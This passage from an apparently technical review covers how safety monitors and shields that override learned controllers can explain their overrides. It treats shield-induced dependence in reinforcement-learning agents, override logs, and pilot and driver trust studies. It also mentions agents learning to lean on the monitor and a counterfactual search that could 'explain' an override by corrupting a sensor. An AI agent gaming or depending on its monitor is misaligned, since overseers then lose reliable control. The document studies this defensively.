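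The remaining correction is a speed of at least 0.35 but below 0.45 m/s. The tree therefore predicts that the robot would cause interference at 0.3 m/s but not at 0.2 or 0.4 m/s. This could be true, since a slightly faster robot may pass before the person arrives, but it could also result from a few unusual recordings. A reader cannot tell which from the rule alone.

Peddi and Bezzo's 2022 monitor produces the same kind of redundancy. Its example lists four speed ranges: below 0.45 m/s, from 0.45 to 0.65, from 0.65 to 0.75, and above 0.95. The first three merge into "below 0.75 m/s". A separate tree estimates the reward for each speed and ranks them, so the cuts at 0.45 and 0.65 don't help explain the robot's choice. The simulated training used speeds in steps of 0.1 m/s up to 1 m/s, so the range above 0.95 is based on a single speed.

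The explanation given for predicting interference in that example is that d_x > −0.5 and 0.9 < v_h < 1.1, meaning that the person is no more than half a metre behind the robot and is walking at 0.9 to 1.1 m/s. Both conditions are necessary in the tree, and the counterfactuals cover every other case. The explanation is a sufficient and minimal account of the monitor.

The tree's speed condition is doubtful as a claim about how people's walking speed affects interference. According to the tree, the robot would not have interfered with someone walking at 0.8 or 1.2 m/s, but every simulated person in the training data had a nominal speed of 1 m/s. Other speeds would appear mainly when a person was slowing down near a goal or moving out of the robot's way, so the condition may describe those moments rather than any effect of walking speed. Training with people who normally walk at different speeds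 would help settle the question.

### A counterfactual that contains another

The 2021 prediction rules have a more basic fault. The tree predicts interference because d′ < 0.24 and d_x < 1.76, where d′ is the rate at which the gap grows and d_x is how far ahead the person is. Peddi and Bezzo then print four counterfactuals. The first two are

d′ > 0.24 and d_x < 1.15

θ > −56 and d′ > 0.24 and d_x < 1.15,

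where θ is the person's relative heading in degrees. Anything that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. Two leaves of one decision tree cannot overlap in this way, because each case follows a single path to a single leaf. The list must therefore contain an error, and a reversed inequality sign in front of 1.15 is the most likely explanation. Reversing the sign in either rule would remove the overlap, but the two repairs lead to different answers for the person in the example, whose d_x was 1.43 m, d′ was −0.43 m/s and θ was −81°.

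| Version of the list | Prediction if the gap had been growing faster than 0.24 m/s | Quantities sufficient to explain "interfering" |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | Interfering | d_x alone |
| Sign reversed in the second rule | Interfering | d_x and d′, or d_x and θ |
| Sign reversed in the first rule | Not interfering | d_x and d′ |

If the error occurred only when the rules were written out for publication, it would not have affected the robot. But it changes the answer a reader would get to an obvious question, and it affects whether the reason given was minimal. Software could catch such errors by checking that every possible case falls under exactly one printed rule.

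Another of the four counterfactuals omits a distance that would also have to change. It requires the person to be more than 1.83 m ahead (d_x) and less than 4.65 m away in total. The actual person was 1.43 m ahead, 4.71 m to the side and 4.93 m away in total. Meeting both conditions would also require the distance to the side to shrink by at least 43 cm, which the rule does not mention. Because the three distances are geometrically linked, changing only the two that the rule names would give an impossible position.

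### When the data change

The explanation for the same observation can also change when a monitor gets new data. In Peddi and Bezzo's laboratory test with missing training data, adding one encounter to the library changed the robot's correction on the next run. The change was an improvement, but a rule printed before the encounter no longer described the monitor.

A rule changes more easily when fewer recordings support it. In the 2022 monitor, a prediction based on three harmless encounters reverses after four bad ones in the same state, while one based on ten harmless encounters reverses after eleven, but the printed rule is the same in both cases. Peddi and Bezzo show that new data can improve the robot's behaviour, but not how often the reasons change. An engineer could measure that by repeatedly leaving out a tenth of the recordings, regrowing the tree, and counting how often the same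 observation receives a different reason.

Changes of this kind also interfere with the basic test of accuracy, which is to run the monitor again on the logged inputs. If the monitor has learned since the override, the second run may produce a different tree, so the log has to record which version of the data the monitor used. The 2022 monitor's software doesn't keep individual encounters and so can't reconstruct its earlier counts, which means the engineer must save a copy of them.

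Model-based monitors can have the same problem. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* changes continuously as new data arrive, so an explanation tree built from it would have to change too. A state's label could change from critical to safe because the model had improved, even though the real danger was the same.

Research on explaining other classifiers has addressed part of this problem. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents a method for finding counterfactuals that will probably remain valid after the data or the model is updated, since an update can invalidate advice that people have already received. For the pedestrian robot, the method might recommend 0.1 m/s instead of 0.24 m/s when the cut-off is 0.25 m/s. That advice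 would still be valid after a small shift in the cut-off, but the robot would travel more slowly than the current tree requires.

### Counterfactuals tested by simulation

Peddi and Bezzo's counterfactuals show what would have changed the tree's prediction. Testing whether the same change would also have prevented the interference requires an experiment or a simulation.

Debugging tools for autonomous systems take the second approach. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) presents DeCaF, which starts from a failed run and searches for changes to the inputs that restore correct behaviour. It then describes in plain language which inputs it changed, by how much and when. For a braking system, it might explain that the vehicle would have stopped in time if the brake command had been 20% stronger between the second and third seconds.

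DeCaF also generalises from these cases to a condition under which the system should succeed. There is a trade-off between the condition's safety and its coverage. One group of configurations produced the conditions that best excluded failures. The paper attributes this to those configurations finding fewer valid counterfactuals and staying within a small region. Other configurations scored roughly 15 to 20% lower on safety but covered far more of the successful behaviour. A cautious condition may therefore be accurate but omit many ways the failure could have been avoided.

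*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares its search method with DeCaF and with random changes. It evaluates each counterfactual by whether the change avoids the original failure, how close the new run is to the failed one, and how long the search takes. The method uses a third of its simulation runs to identify which features of the run were necessary for the failure, then concentrates its changes on those features. The paper concludes that this makes the changes more targeted.

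These tools explain a system's failures rather than a monitor's decisions. An engineer could adapt them by treating an override as the failure and searching for the smallest change that would have avoided it. The changed run would also have to be safe. Otherwise, the smallest change might be to corrupt a sensor so that the monitor did not detect the danger.

*Safety Monitor and Counterfactual Explanations for Learning-Enabled CPS* (Dong, 2025) develops the monitor and the explanations separately. The monitor predicts whether a human-machine interaction will meet its safety requirements. The counterfactuals are alternative sequences of actions that would have given a reinforcement-learning agent a better outcome, and a later version of the method also keeps them consistent with formal safety rules. They could show what the agent should have done before an override, but they do not explain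 the monitor's prediction.

It therefore helps to specify which kind of counterfactual an explanation contains. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) derives five types from a set of desirable properties. Some are local and concern a single decision, while others are global and concern the system's reasoning as a whole. The pedestrian robot's counterfactuals are strictly local, because the software grows a new tree for each observation. By contrast, the Level 1 tree for a shield applies to every state in the model.

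A simulation can also test whether the override itself helped. *RESCUE* does this for robot arms by saving the state of a simulation, then continuing from that point with and without the intervention. The comparison is valid only if the restored simulation behaves like the original. In one test, 3,000 replays reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. But another check, with a known correct answer, showed that the robot was receiving mismatched observations in one set of tests, so the researchers corrected the software and repeated the affected runs.

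The same experiments show how an explanation based on a statistical threshold can become false. The researchers set one monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate in the main tests was 26.5%. An explanation that the robot's score had reached "a level seen in only one successful run in twenty" would have been true of the validation data but badly wrong about the new runs.

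### The five questions, case by case

The table below applies the five questions about an override to the main cases. An answer counts as available if the monitor's rules or trees contain it, even if an engineer would have to extract it.

| Question | Simplex with a formula | Simplex with computed reachable states | Shield with three levels of trees | Peddi and Bezzo's robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
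| What triggered the override? | Yes, exactly | Yes, but often unreadable without a witness | Yes, exactly for the state's category in the model | Yes, for the tree grown at that moment |
| Why was the proposed action unsafe? | Only if the rule checks the actual command | Only if the analysis uses the actual command | Yes, with a lower bound on the risk | In part, as a pattern in past encounters |
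| Why did the monitor choose this replacement? | Yes, if there is only one fallback | Yes, if there is only one fallback | In part, as a list of allowed actions | In part, because the printed rules omit the scores used for ranking |
| Why did the controller propose its action? | No | No | No | No |
| What would have avoided the override? | Yes, by solving the formula | Only by repeating the analysis with other values | In part, from other branches of the Level 2 tree | Yes for the prediction, but without proof that it holds for real people |

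## What do explanations of overrides leave out about the learned agent?

An explanation that gives only the monitor's reason for an override leaves out why the agent chose the unsafe action. Suppose three learned agents each command full acceleration at 10 m/s, 11.3 m from an obstacle, and the monitor overrides all three because the gap is below the required 11.41 m. The first agent misread the distance, the second learned in training that obstacles usually move out of the way, and the third learned to rely on the monitor to brake. All three overrides get the same explanation, but an engineer would have to repair the first agent's perception, give the second different training data, and change how the third trains alongside its monitor.

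### What the consequence tree assumes

The explained shield by Rieder and colleagues explains more than most monitors do, because its Level 3 tree shows what could follow from a blocked action. But every later action in the tree is the safest one available, and the real agent may behave differently. In the earlier example of a vehicle 4 m from an object, the tree shows the vehicle braking after the blocked action and still reaching the object within two more steps. An agent that kept its speed would reach it in one. The tree would be the same whether the agent braked or kept its speed, so it cannot show whether the agent would have tried to recover.

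The tree still serves its purpose, which is to justify blocking the action. Rieder and colleagues contrast their method with attempts to explain an agent's full decision-making intent.

An engineer with access to the trained network could build a second tree in which the agent's own choices follow the blocked action. If the risk were 8% when the safest actions followed and 60% when the agent's own choices did, the blocked action would be only one of several mistakes. This tree would describe the agent's behavior but still wouldn't explain the reasons for it.

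### What agents fail to learn from a shield

Overrides during training also change what the agent learns. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the network estimates 5 for turning left and 3 for turning right, but a shield always blocks the left turn because it leads to a crash. The agent turns right, and training corrects only the estimate for turning right. If an engineer later removes the shield, the agent may turn left and crash.

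*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests this in a two-player version of the video game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by making the other snake crash into it. The researchers trained agents for 270,000 steps in four setups. One had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked risky actions without notifying the agent. The other two had "informed" shields, which also subtracted 100 points for each blocked action. One of these was strict, with a risk limit of 1%, and the other was permissive, with a limit of 50%.

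During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. Penalties under the permissive shield raised the reward slightly further. The strict shield did a little worse than the permissive one because it kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the other snake time to win.

The order changed when the researchers removed the shield. The table gives the number of wins in 1,000 games for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

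| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield without penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

In games played without a shield, the agent that had trained without one won 172 more games than the agent that had trained with an uninformative shield. Penalties recovered less than half of that difference. With a shield in place, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a range small enough to be due to chance. The shielded games alone therefore don't show how different the agents were.

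The table appears to describe one trained agent per row, so the exact differences may not be repeatable. A more cautious agent that concentrated on apples showed a similar pattern. Strict penalties clearly reduced its collisions compared with the other shields, but the agent trained without a shield still did better.

The paper suggests that penalties worked poorly because the shield penalises actions that might lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent never connects the penalty with the collision. Penalties worked better for Phan and colleagues, whose rover made over 90% fewer unsafe proposals after retraining. But they started from a network that could already do the task, and their penalty was twice the reward for reaching the target, whereas the penalty in Snake only equalled the reward for winning. Either difference could explain the better result.

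### Agents that depend on their monitor

An agent can also learn to use the monitor as part of its strategy. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to look for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They combined two training algorithms with four kinds of monitor and several ways of reporting overrides to the agent, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They then tested every agent 100 times with its monitor and without it. An agent depends on the monitor if its performance drops sharply when the monitor is off.

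The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m, so the agent has to slow down slightly more than the monitor requires.

These are the average success rates for one algorithm, with a Simplex monitor that simulates its fallback before each decision:

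| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In 2D docking, agents trained without penalties looked excellent until the monitor was turned off. Penalties reduced their dependence on the monitor but did not remove it. In 3D docking, agents trained with penalties did just as well without the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries some risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether a particular agent becomes dependent.

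The penalty in the docking tasks was small. The agent lost 0.001 points for each overridden step and earned 1 point for docking, so an agent that relied on the monitor for 100 steps lost a tenth of the docking reward. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of larger penalties to future work.

Across all the experiments, the most reliable way to get an agent that performs well alone was to train it without a monitor and penalise actual safety violations. When training itself has to be safe, the paper recommends a monitor with penalties. Simplex monitors with a precomputed safe region worked better than monitors that make small corrections. A Simplex monitor intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more situations for itself.

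*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that keeping the monitor helped. Its agents control a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor, and choose both each command and how long to wait before the next one. Disabling the overrides and their penalties shortened the average interval between commands by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the cart and quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. Because the comparison removes the overrides and penalties together, it cannot separate their effects. It also does not test whether an agent trained with the monitor could control the system without it. In a variant with a fixed interval, the monitor overrode the pendulum's agent in 80.6% of steps, so most of that system's behaviour came from the conventional backup controller.

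### Approximating the agent with a simpler model

Researchers can study the agent itself by fitting a readable model to its decisions. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) proposes turning such models into monitors. The model would keep only what the controller has learned that is relevant to a given safety rule, and the monitor would report violations to a human operator. Lukina reports that she and her colleagues previously used decision trees to approximate learned controllers and expose their safety weaknesses. The proposal is a one-page outline without measurements, and she warns that a monitor may miss problems outside its specification.

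The usual measure of such a tree is its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the agent. High fidelity can hide the errors that matter most. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 recorded proposals were unsafe, a tree that mispredicted exactly those 100 would have a fidelity of 99%. Anyone who wants to explain overrides should therefore measure fidelity separately on the proposals the monitor blocked.

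*xSRL*, by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, measures fidelity for agents with and without safety mechanisms. The software groups similar states into the nodes of a graph and draws arrows for the actions that lead from one group to another. It also trains two networks to estimate the reward and the risk that follow from each action. The networks need only recordings of the agent's behaviour, not access to its internal structure.

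The researchers compared the graphs with about 2,000 steps of behaviour in a navigation task. The graph correctly predicted 63.4% of an ordinary agent's actions, and 42.8% when an attacker forced harmful actions on the agent half the time. It was least accurate for three agents with safety mechanisms, predicting between 31.7% and 34.3% of their actions. Two of those three use a separate safety policy to replace risky actions, much as a fallback does, so they are the kind of system whose overrides need explaining.

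For those two agents, the graph also labels each decision as "task" or "safety", depending on which policy usually makes it. The labels were right 59.2% of the time for one agent and 94.7% for the other. The task policy made most of the second agent's decisions, so a graph that labelled every decision "task" would also have scored well.

The risk estimates were also rough. The paper's introduction gives an error below 33.5%, but in the results the error is that low for only one of the five agents. For the other four, it ranges from 43.1% to 62.8%.

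### Rules that can be tested by enforcing them

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract separate rules for when the agent takes an action and when it avoids one, instead of one model of the whole agent. Their software identifies what the agent avoids by looking up the action that the agent's network rates lowest. Override logs do not normally record that action.

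The software favours rules based on the quantities that most influence the agent's choices. It then tests each rule on decisions it set aside earlier, and discards those that are wrong too often or apply too rarely. Accuracy takes priority over coverage, so the remaining rules describe only part of the agent's behaviour.

In one rule from Pac-Man, the agent goes north if there is food to the north, a particular ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. A person would probably expect the same behaviour in other directions. Tappler and colleagues therefore let an engineer specify symmetries, which the software uses to turn a rule about north into rules about south, east and west.

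The software then enforces the new rules while the agent plays. If the agent earns more reward, it had probably learned the right behaviour in one direction without applying it in the others. The overrides therefore test the agent, and a rule that raises the reward identifies a weakness. Tappler and colleagues report that this method exposed weaknesses in eleven environments, six based on Pac-Man and five on motorway driving, and that enforcing useful rules raised the reward.

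An improvement is good evidence that the agent was doing something worse before, but it doesn't show what inside the network caused the weakness. The method can also find only weaknesses related to symmetries that an engineer thought of.

### Following an agent's progress step by step

A different approach compares the agent's behaviour with human-written tasks and rules. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) expresses these in linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. At each step of a recorded run, the software labels every rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated.

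One experiment applied this method to an agent that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. One rule required the agent to eventually open the door whenever it had the key. After 20 rounds of training, the agent collected the key in 21 of 25 runs but went on to open the door in only one of them. After 40 rounds, it completed both steps in 11 of 25 runs. The total reward reflects this improvement, but the labels also identify opening the door as the step the agent had been failing.

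The labels also explained why, after 32 rounds, the agent seemed to reach the chest earlier on average than it opened the door, even though the chest was behind the door. Only two of 100 runs had reached the chest, and both were unusually quick.

In the second test, the software analysed a 3,400-step run of a trained agent in the game Minecraft. The labels showed that the agent could not yet make a stone pickaxe at step 600 because it had a stick but no stone. Each such query took about 2.5 seconds. But four of the five rules described how the game works, such as which materials a tool requires. Any player must obey these rules, so they show how far this agent had got but little about how it makes decisions.

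If the software identifies the events in a recording correctly, the labels follow exactly from the rules. The method does not describe the agent's reasoning, so there is no measure of how faithful the labels are to it. For the braking vehicle, the labels could show that the agent had not started to slow down before the override, but not whether it had misread the distance. Brindise and colleagues add that the method needs complete recordings, which limits its use while a run is in progress.

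### What warnings and override logs can reveal

If a monitor repeatedly flags the same behaviour, its records should help engineers find the agent's faults. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) provides the best support for this. Its experiment started with a neural network that flew a simulated delivery drone among 1,024 others, and a second network that served as a safety certificate. The certificate is a function of the state that should be negative in every unsafe state and should not fall too quickly as the drone moves.

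Over 1,000 simulated runs, monitors collected problem states, and the researchers retrained both networks on them. A simple monitor recorded only states in which the drone was already unsafe. Another also recorded states that broke the certificate's conditions, and a third tried to predict violations. The table shows the share of time the drone spent in safe states after retraining, with the predictive monitor in its most economical setting.

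| Monitor | States collected | Time in safe states after repair |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 93.99% |
| Simple | 878 | 96.61% |
| Certificate | 548 | 99.13% |
| Predictive | 146 | 99.06% |

The certificate monitor's records reduced the unsafe time by about 86%, compared with 44% for the simple monitor's, although the certificate monitor collected fewer states. Records from before an accident were evidently more useful than records of the accident itself. But the repair does not guarantee safety. Even afterwards, the certificate broke the limit on how fast its value may fall about 9% of the time, so it did not prove the drone safe. Yu and colleagues also say the method works best on a network that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

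The monitors in this experiment gave warnings but never took control, so the recordings include what the drone's network did after each warning. When a monitor overrides an agent, the fallback takes control, and the log shows the agent's behaviour only up to that point and the fallback's behaviour afterwards. Some systems also record the actions the agent would have taken while the fallback was in control, but only in the states that the fallback reached.

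An earlier fault can therefore hide a later one. Suppose the agent in the braking vehicle always approaches obstacles at 10 m/s. The monitor takes over at about 11.4 m every time, and the log records the agent's proposals to keep going at that distance. An engineer uses the log to retrain the agent, which now slows to 2 m/s. At that speed the monitor requires a gap of only 0.69 m, so the agent is in control 3 m from the obstacle for the first time. If its network misjudges distances below 5 m, the engineer could not have found that fault in the old log.

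The log also includes overrides that were the monitor's mistakes. In the false-alarm example from the first section, 49 of 67 overrides were unnecessary. An engineer who treated every override as an error by the agent would penalise 49 safe commands and teach the agent to be as overcautious as the monitor.

To find the states the agent would have reached without the override, an engineer can load each logged override into a simulator, switch off the monitor and let the agent continue. This would distinguish agents that were about to brake from those that would have crashed, and would expose faults that appear only later. The results would depend on how well the simulator matches the real machine. The engineer would also need to start simulations from enough other situations to include those in which the monitor should have intervened but didn't.

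## Do explanations help the people who must act on an override?

An operator with a few seconds to act needs to know only what triggers the override and, if there is still time, what would avoid it. An engineer who has to repair the system needs answers to all five questions about the override, especially why the learned controller proposed its action. An investigator needs evidence of the trigger, of any danger in the proposed action, and of what would have avoided the override. A certifier, who approves the design before anyone uses it, needs those answers for every override the rule could produce.

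An explanation may please people, increase their trust in the machine, help them predict the next override, or improve their decisions. It can do one of these without the others, and more trust is not always good. If a monitor assumes dry brakes on a wet road, an explanation that makes the driver trust the monitor may also make the driver brake too late.

### What an F-16 pilot sees and hears

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, alerts the pilot before it acts. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's line of sight, move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will take over. They show how close the override is, but not the reason for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot also hears a warning. The system then flies its recovery manoeuvre and returns control.

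A conscious pilot can help with the recovery. The first pilot the system saved also pulled back on the stick, which raised the pull-up from the automatic five times the force of gravity to seven. The aircraft recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than it would have without the pilot's help. An unconscious pilot can't use the chevrons or any other explanation, so the rescue can't depend on one. In *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, a pilot who blacked out recalls only waking up and hearing "recover". Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since late 2014.

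Pilots can switch the system off, so their trust in it matters before any emergency. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms. To achieve this, the developers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and recover manually when they were no longer comfortable continuing. The results showed how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The system had to wait until then, but still intervene early enough for the aircraft to clear the ground.

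The pilots' trust also came from the system's reliability and from a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training. Their reports suggest that the chevrons helped them anticipate what the system would do, but the study had no comparison group without chevrons, and test pilots with long experience of the system are not typical users.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots while the system was in field use. They found that pilots generally trusted it to an appropriate degree, and that its reliable performance, including lives saved, influenced this trust. Lyons says in an Air University article that pilots did not really like the system at first because it took full control of the aircraft. Experience with the system seems to have won them over more than the display did.

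The chevrons may also encourage risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground, and Ho and colleagues found that the cue could change how pilots fly. An accurate cue could therefore improve pilots' predictions but worsen their decisions. Both studies relied on what pilots said, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Telling drivers why the car acts

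Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested explanations of a car that overrides its driver. Sixty-four students drove a simulator that braked automatically for obstacles. About a second before the car braked, one group heard a voice say "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both, and a control group heard nothing.

Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. The difference is large, about 1.3 standard deviations, but it was the only significant effect among six measures of driving, so another experiment would need to confirm it. Hearing only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") made no difference compared with hearing nothing.

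Drivers who heard a reason also rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, by just over half a standard deviation. Koo and colleagues conclude that drivers liked "Obstacle ahead" best and that the combined message made them anxious, even though it led to the safest driving. The conclusion about anxiety is doubtful, because the printed scores indicate the opposite on the scale the paper describes.

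The timing of an explanation also affects trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Each person took four trips: one without explanations, one with an explanation before each action, one with an explanation afterwards, and one in which the car asked permission before acting. Trust was highest when the explanation came first. The type of trip accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings, leaving aside differences between people. Explanations given afterwards did not raise trust, and neither timing significantly changed anxiety or mental workload.

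These participants could not take control of the car, and the researchers did not test whether they understood or could predict it. The explanations therefore raised trust, but there is no evidence that they improved understanding. By contrast, Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers who heard an explanation after the car had asked them to take over felt that they understood the system better, but did not trust it significantly more.

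Explaining first is difficult for a monitor that waits until the last safe moment. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) studied takeovers with only seconds to spare. Its 23 participants played a game on a tablet in a simulated self-driving car until a beep signalled that they had 15 seconds to take over. In one version, a spoken explanation followed the beep. The example printed in the paper, about an erratic car ahead whose driver might be ill or drunk, has 35 words in English. At an ordinary speaking pace, it would take about 14 of the 15 seconds.

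One participant in the study by Wiehr and colleagues knew from the beep that it was time to take over, but then forgot because the explanation was distracting. Others found the explanation startling or complicated. These results show that some drivers felt distracted, but the researchers do not report takeover times, so we cannot tell whether the explanation delayed them.

Participants preferred a warning 15 seconds before the beep. Its average rank was similar with an explanation (1.70) and without one (1.87), where 1 was best. Average time pressure was 5.35 on a 20-point scale with the explanation and 2.48 without it, but the paper reports no separate test of this difference. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between any versions. The pandemic interrupted the study before it reached the planned 48 participants, so it could have missed moderate effects. The researchers also cite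 earlier work in which drivers responded faster after an early explanation of the right manoeuvre, so an explanation can improve decisions if it comes soon enough.

### The effect of a wrong explanation

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations, with three versions of the explanation for each. One version was correct, one described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and one was wrong about both. The car drove identically in all three.

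Viewers nevertheless rated its driving ability lower when the explanation was wrong, and they were less comfortable relying on it. More serious errors had larger effects. A monitor that acts correctly could therefore lose an operator's confidence by giving a wrong explanation. The experiment did not include a version without explanations, so it doesn't show that a correct explanation is better than none.

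Viewers could also compare each explanation with the road in front of them. An operator usually cannot check a monitor's assumption about the brakes this way. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. A wrong explanation may therefore reduce trust when people can see the error, but otherwise it may preserve trust that isn't justified.

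### Drivers corrected by a safety filter

A monitor can also gain trust without explaining anything. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two monitors on 83 people in a racing simulator. Both monitors used a neural network to estimate how safe each command would be. For 29 drivers, a last-resort filter replaced the driver's command completely when the car was about to leave the estimated safe region. For another 29, a gradual filter made the smallest correction that would stop the safety margin from shrinking too fast. The other 25 drove without help.

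The gradual filter intervened for more of the driving time than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%) but changed the drivers' commands less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the paper's measure). With the gradual filter, drivers felt significantly more in control and were more satisfied. The two filters did not differ significantly in how often drivers left the track or collided.

Drivers with the gradual filter also rated the assistance as more trustworthy than the unassisted group did, but Oh and colleagues report no similar gain in how well drivers understood the assistant's actions. The researchers had told everyone only that they might receive assistance, so the unassisted group was rating an assistant that never acted. This is a clearer case of trust rising without understanding, although the monitor's behaviour caused it, not an explanation.

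Drivers with the last-resort filter rated it as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated an assistant they did not have. But these ratings came from a questionnaire, and a driver who finds a filter predictable may still predict it badly. To measure prediction directly, researchers could pause the simulator, ask drivers whether the filter will intervene in the next second, and compare their answers with what happens.

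Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues before the filter acts, so that drivers can correct themselves. They caution that visual cues could also change people's behaviour in unintended ways, a concern similar to the one about the F-16's chevrons.

### How much of this applies to learned controllers

None of these studies tested explanations of a monitor overriding a learned controller. Auto GCAS, the automatic brakes and the racing filters all override people, and the self-driving cars in the other experiments followed scenarios the researchers had prepared. The racing study used machine learning, but in the monitor rather than the controller.

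A pilot or driver already knows what they were trying to do before the override. Someone supervising a learned agent may not know what the agent was trying to do, so they need more from an explanation. Rieder and colleagues use trees to explain a shield over such an agent. They measured the size of the trees and left a user study to future work. A smaller tree may be easier to read, but only a test with people can show whether it helps them predict which action the shield will block next.

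The experiments also tested people as pilots, drivers or passengers, not as engineers repairing a system. A test for engineers could use the three agents from the previous section, which accelerate towards an obstacle for different reasons. Researchers could give engineers the logs with or without the monitor's explanation and count how many choose the right repair. The explanation is the same for all three agents, so it should not help the engineers choose, even if they find it clear and convincing.

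### A short message and a full record

The results from Koo and from Wiehr support keeping messages short while the machine is operating. For the braking vehicle, "Braking, obstacle ahead" gives the action and a reason in about two seconds. The log can hold the details that an engineer or investigator needs but the driver has no time to read: the measured and required gaps, the assumed braking, the controller's proposed command, and the monitor version.

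The objection is that the message and the log may disagree. Even when both are true, they can lead people to different conclusions. A passenger who hears "obstacle ahead" may assume that the controller's command was dangerous, even though the log shows it was safe. If the passenger later repeats this assumption to an investigator, the investigator may mistake it for evidence against the controller.

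The message and the log can also contradict each other. Suppose a faulty rangefinder triggers the override, but separate software generates the message from a camera image and reports a pedestrian. If there is no pedestrian, the passenger may lose confidence in the car, as Kaufman's viewers did. If there is one, the passenger will believe a false explanation and have no reason to report the faulty sensor.

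A designer can ensure that the message and the log name the same trigger by generating the message from the logged trigger, with fixed wording for each trigger type. The message may still omit details. The log should also record the message and when the operator received it, because an investigator has to judge the operator's reaction by what the operator knew at the time.

Software can check every statement in the message against the log, but not what drivers will infer from it. To find that out, the designer would have to ask drivers after an override whether the controller's command was dangerous, then compare their answers with the log.
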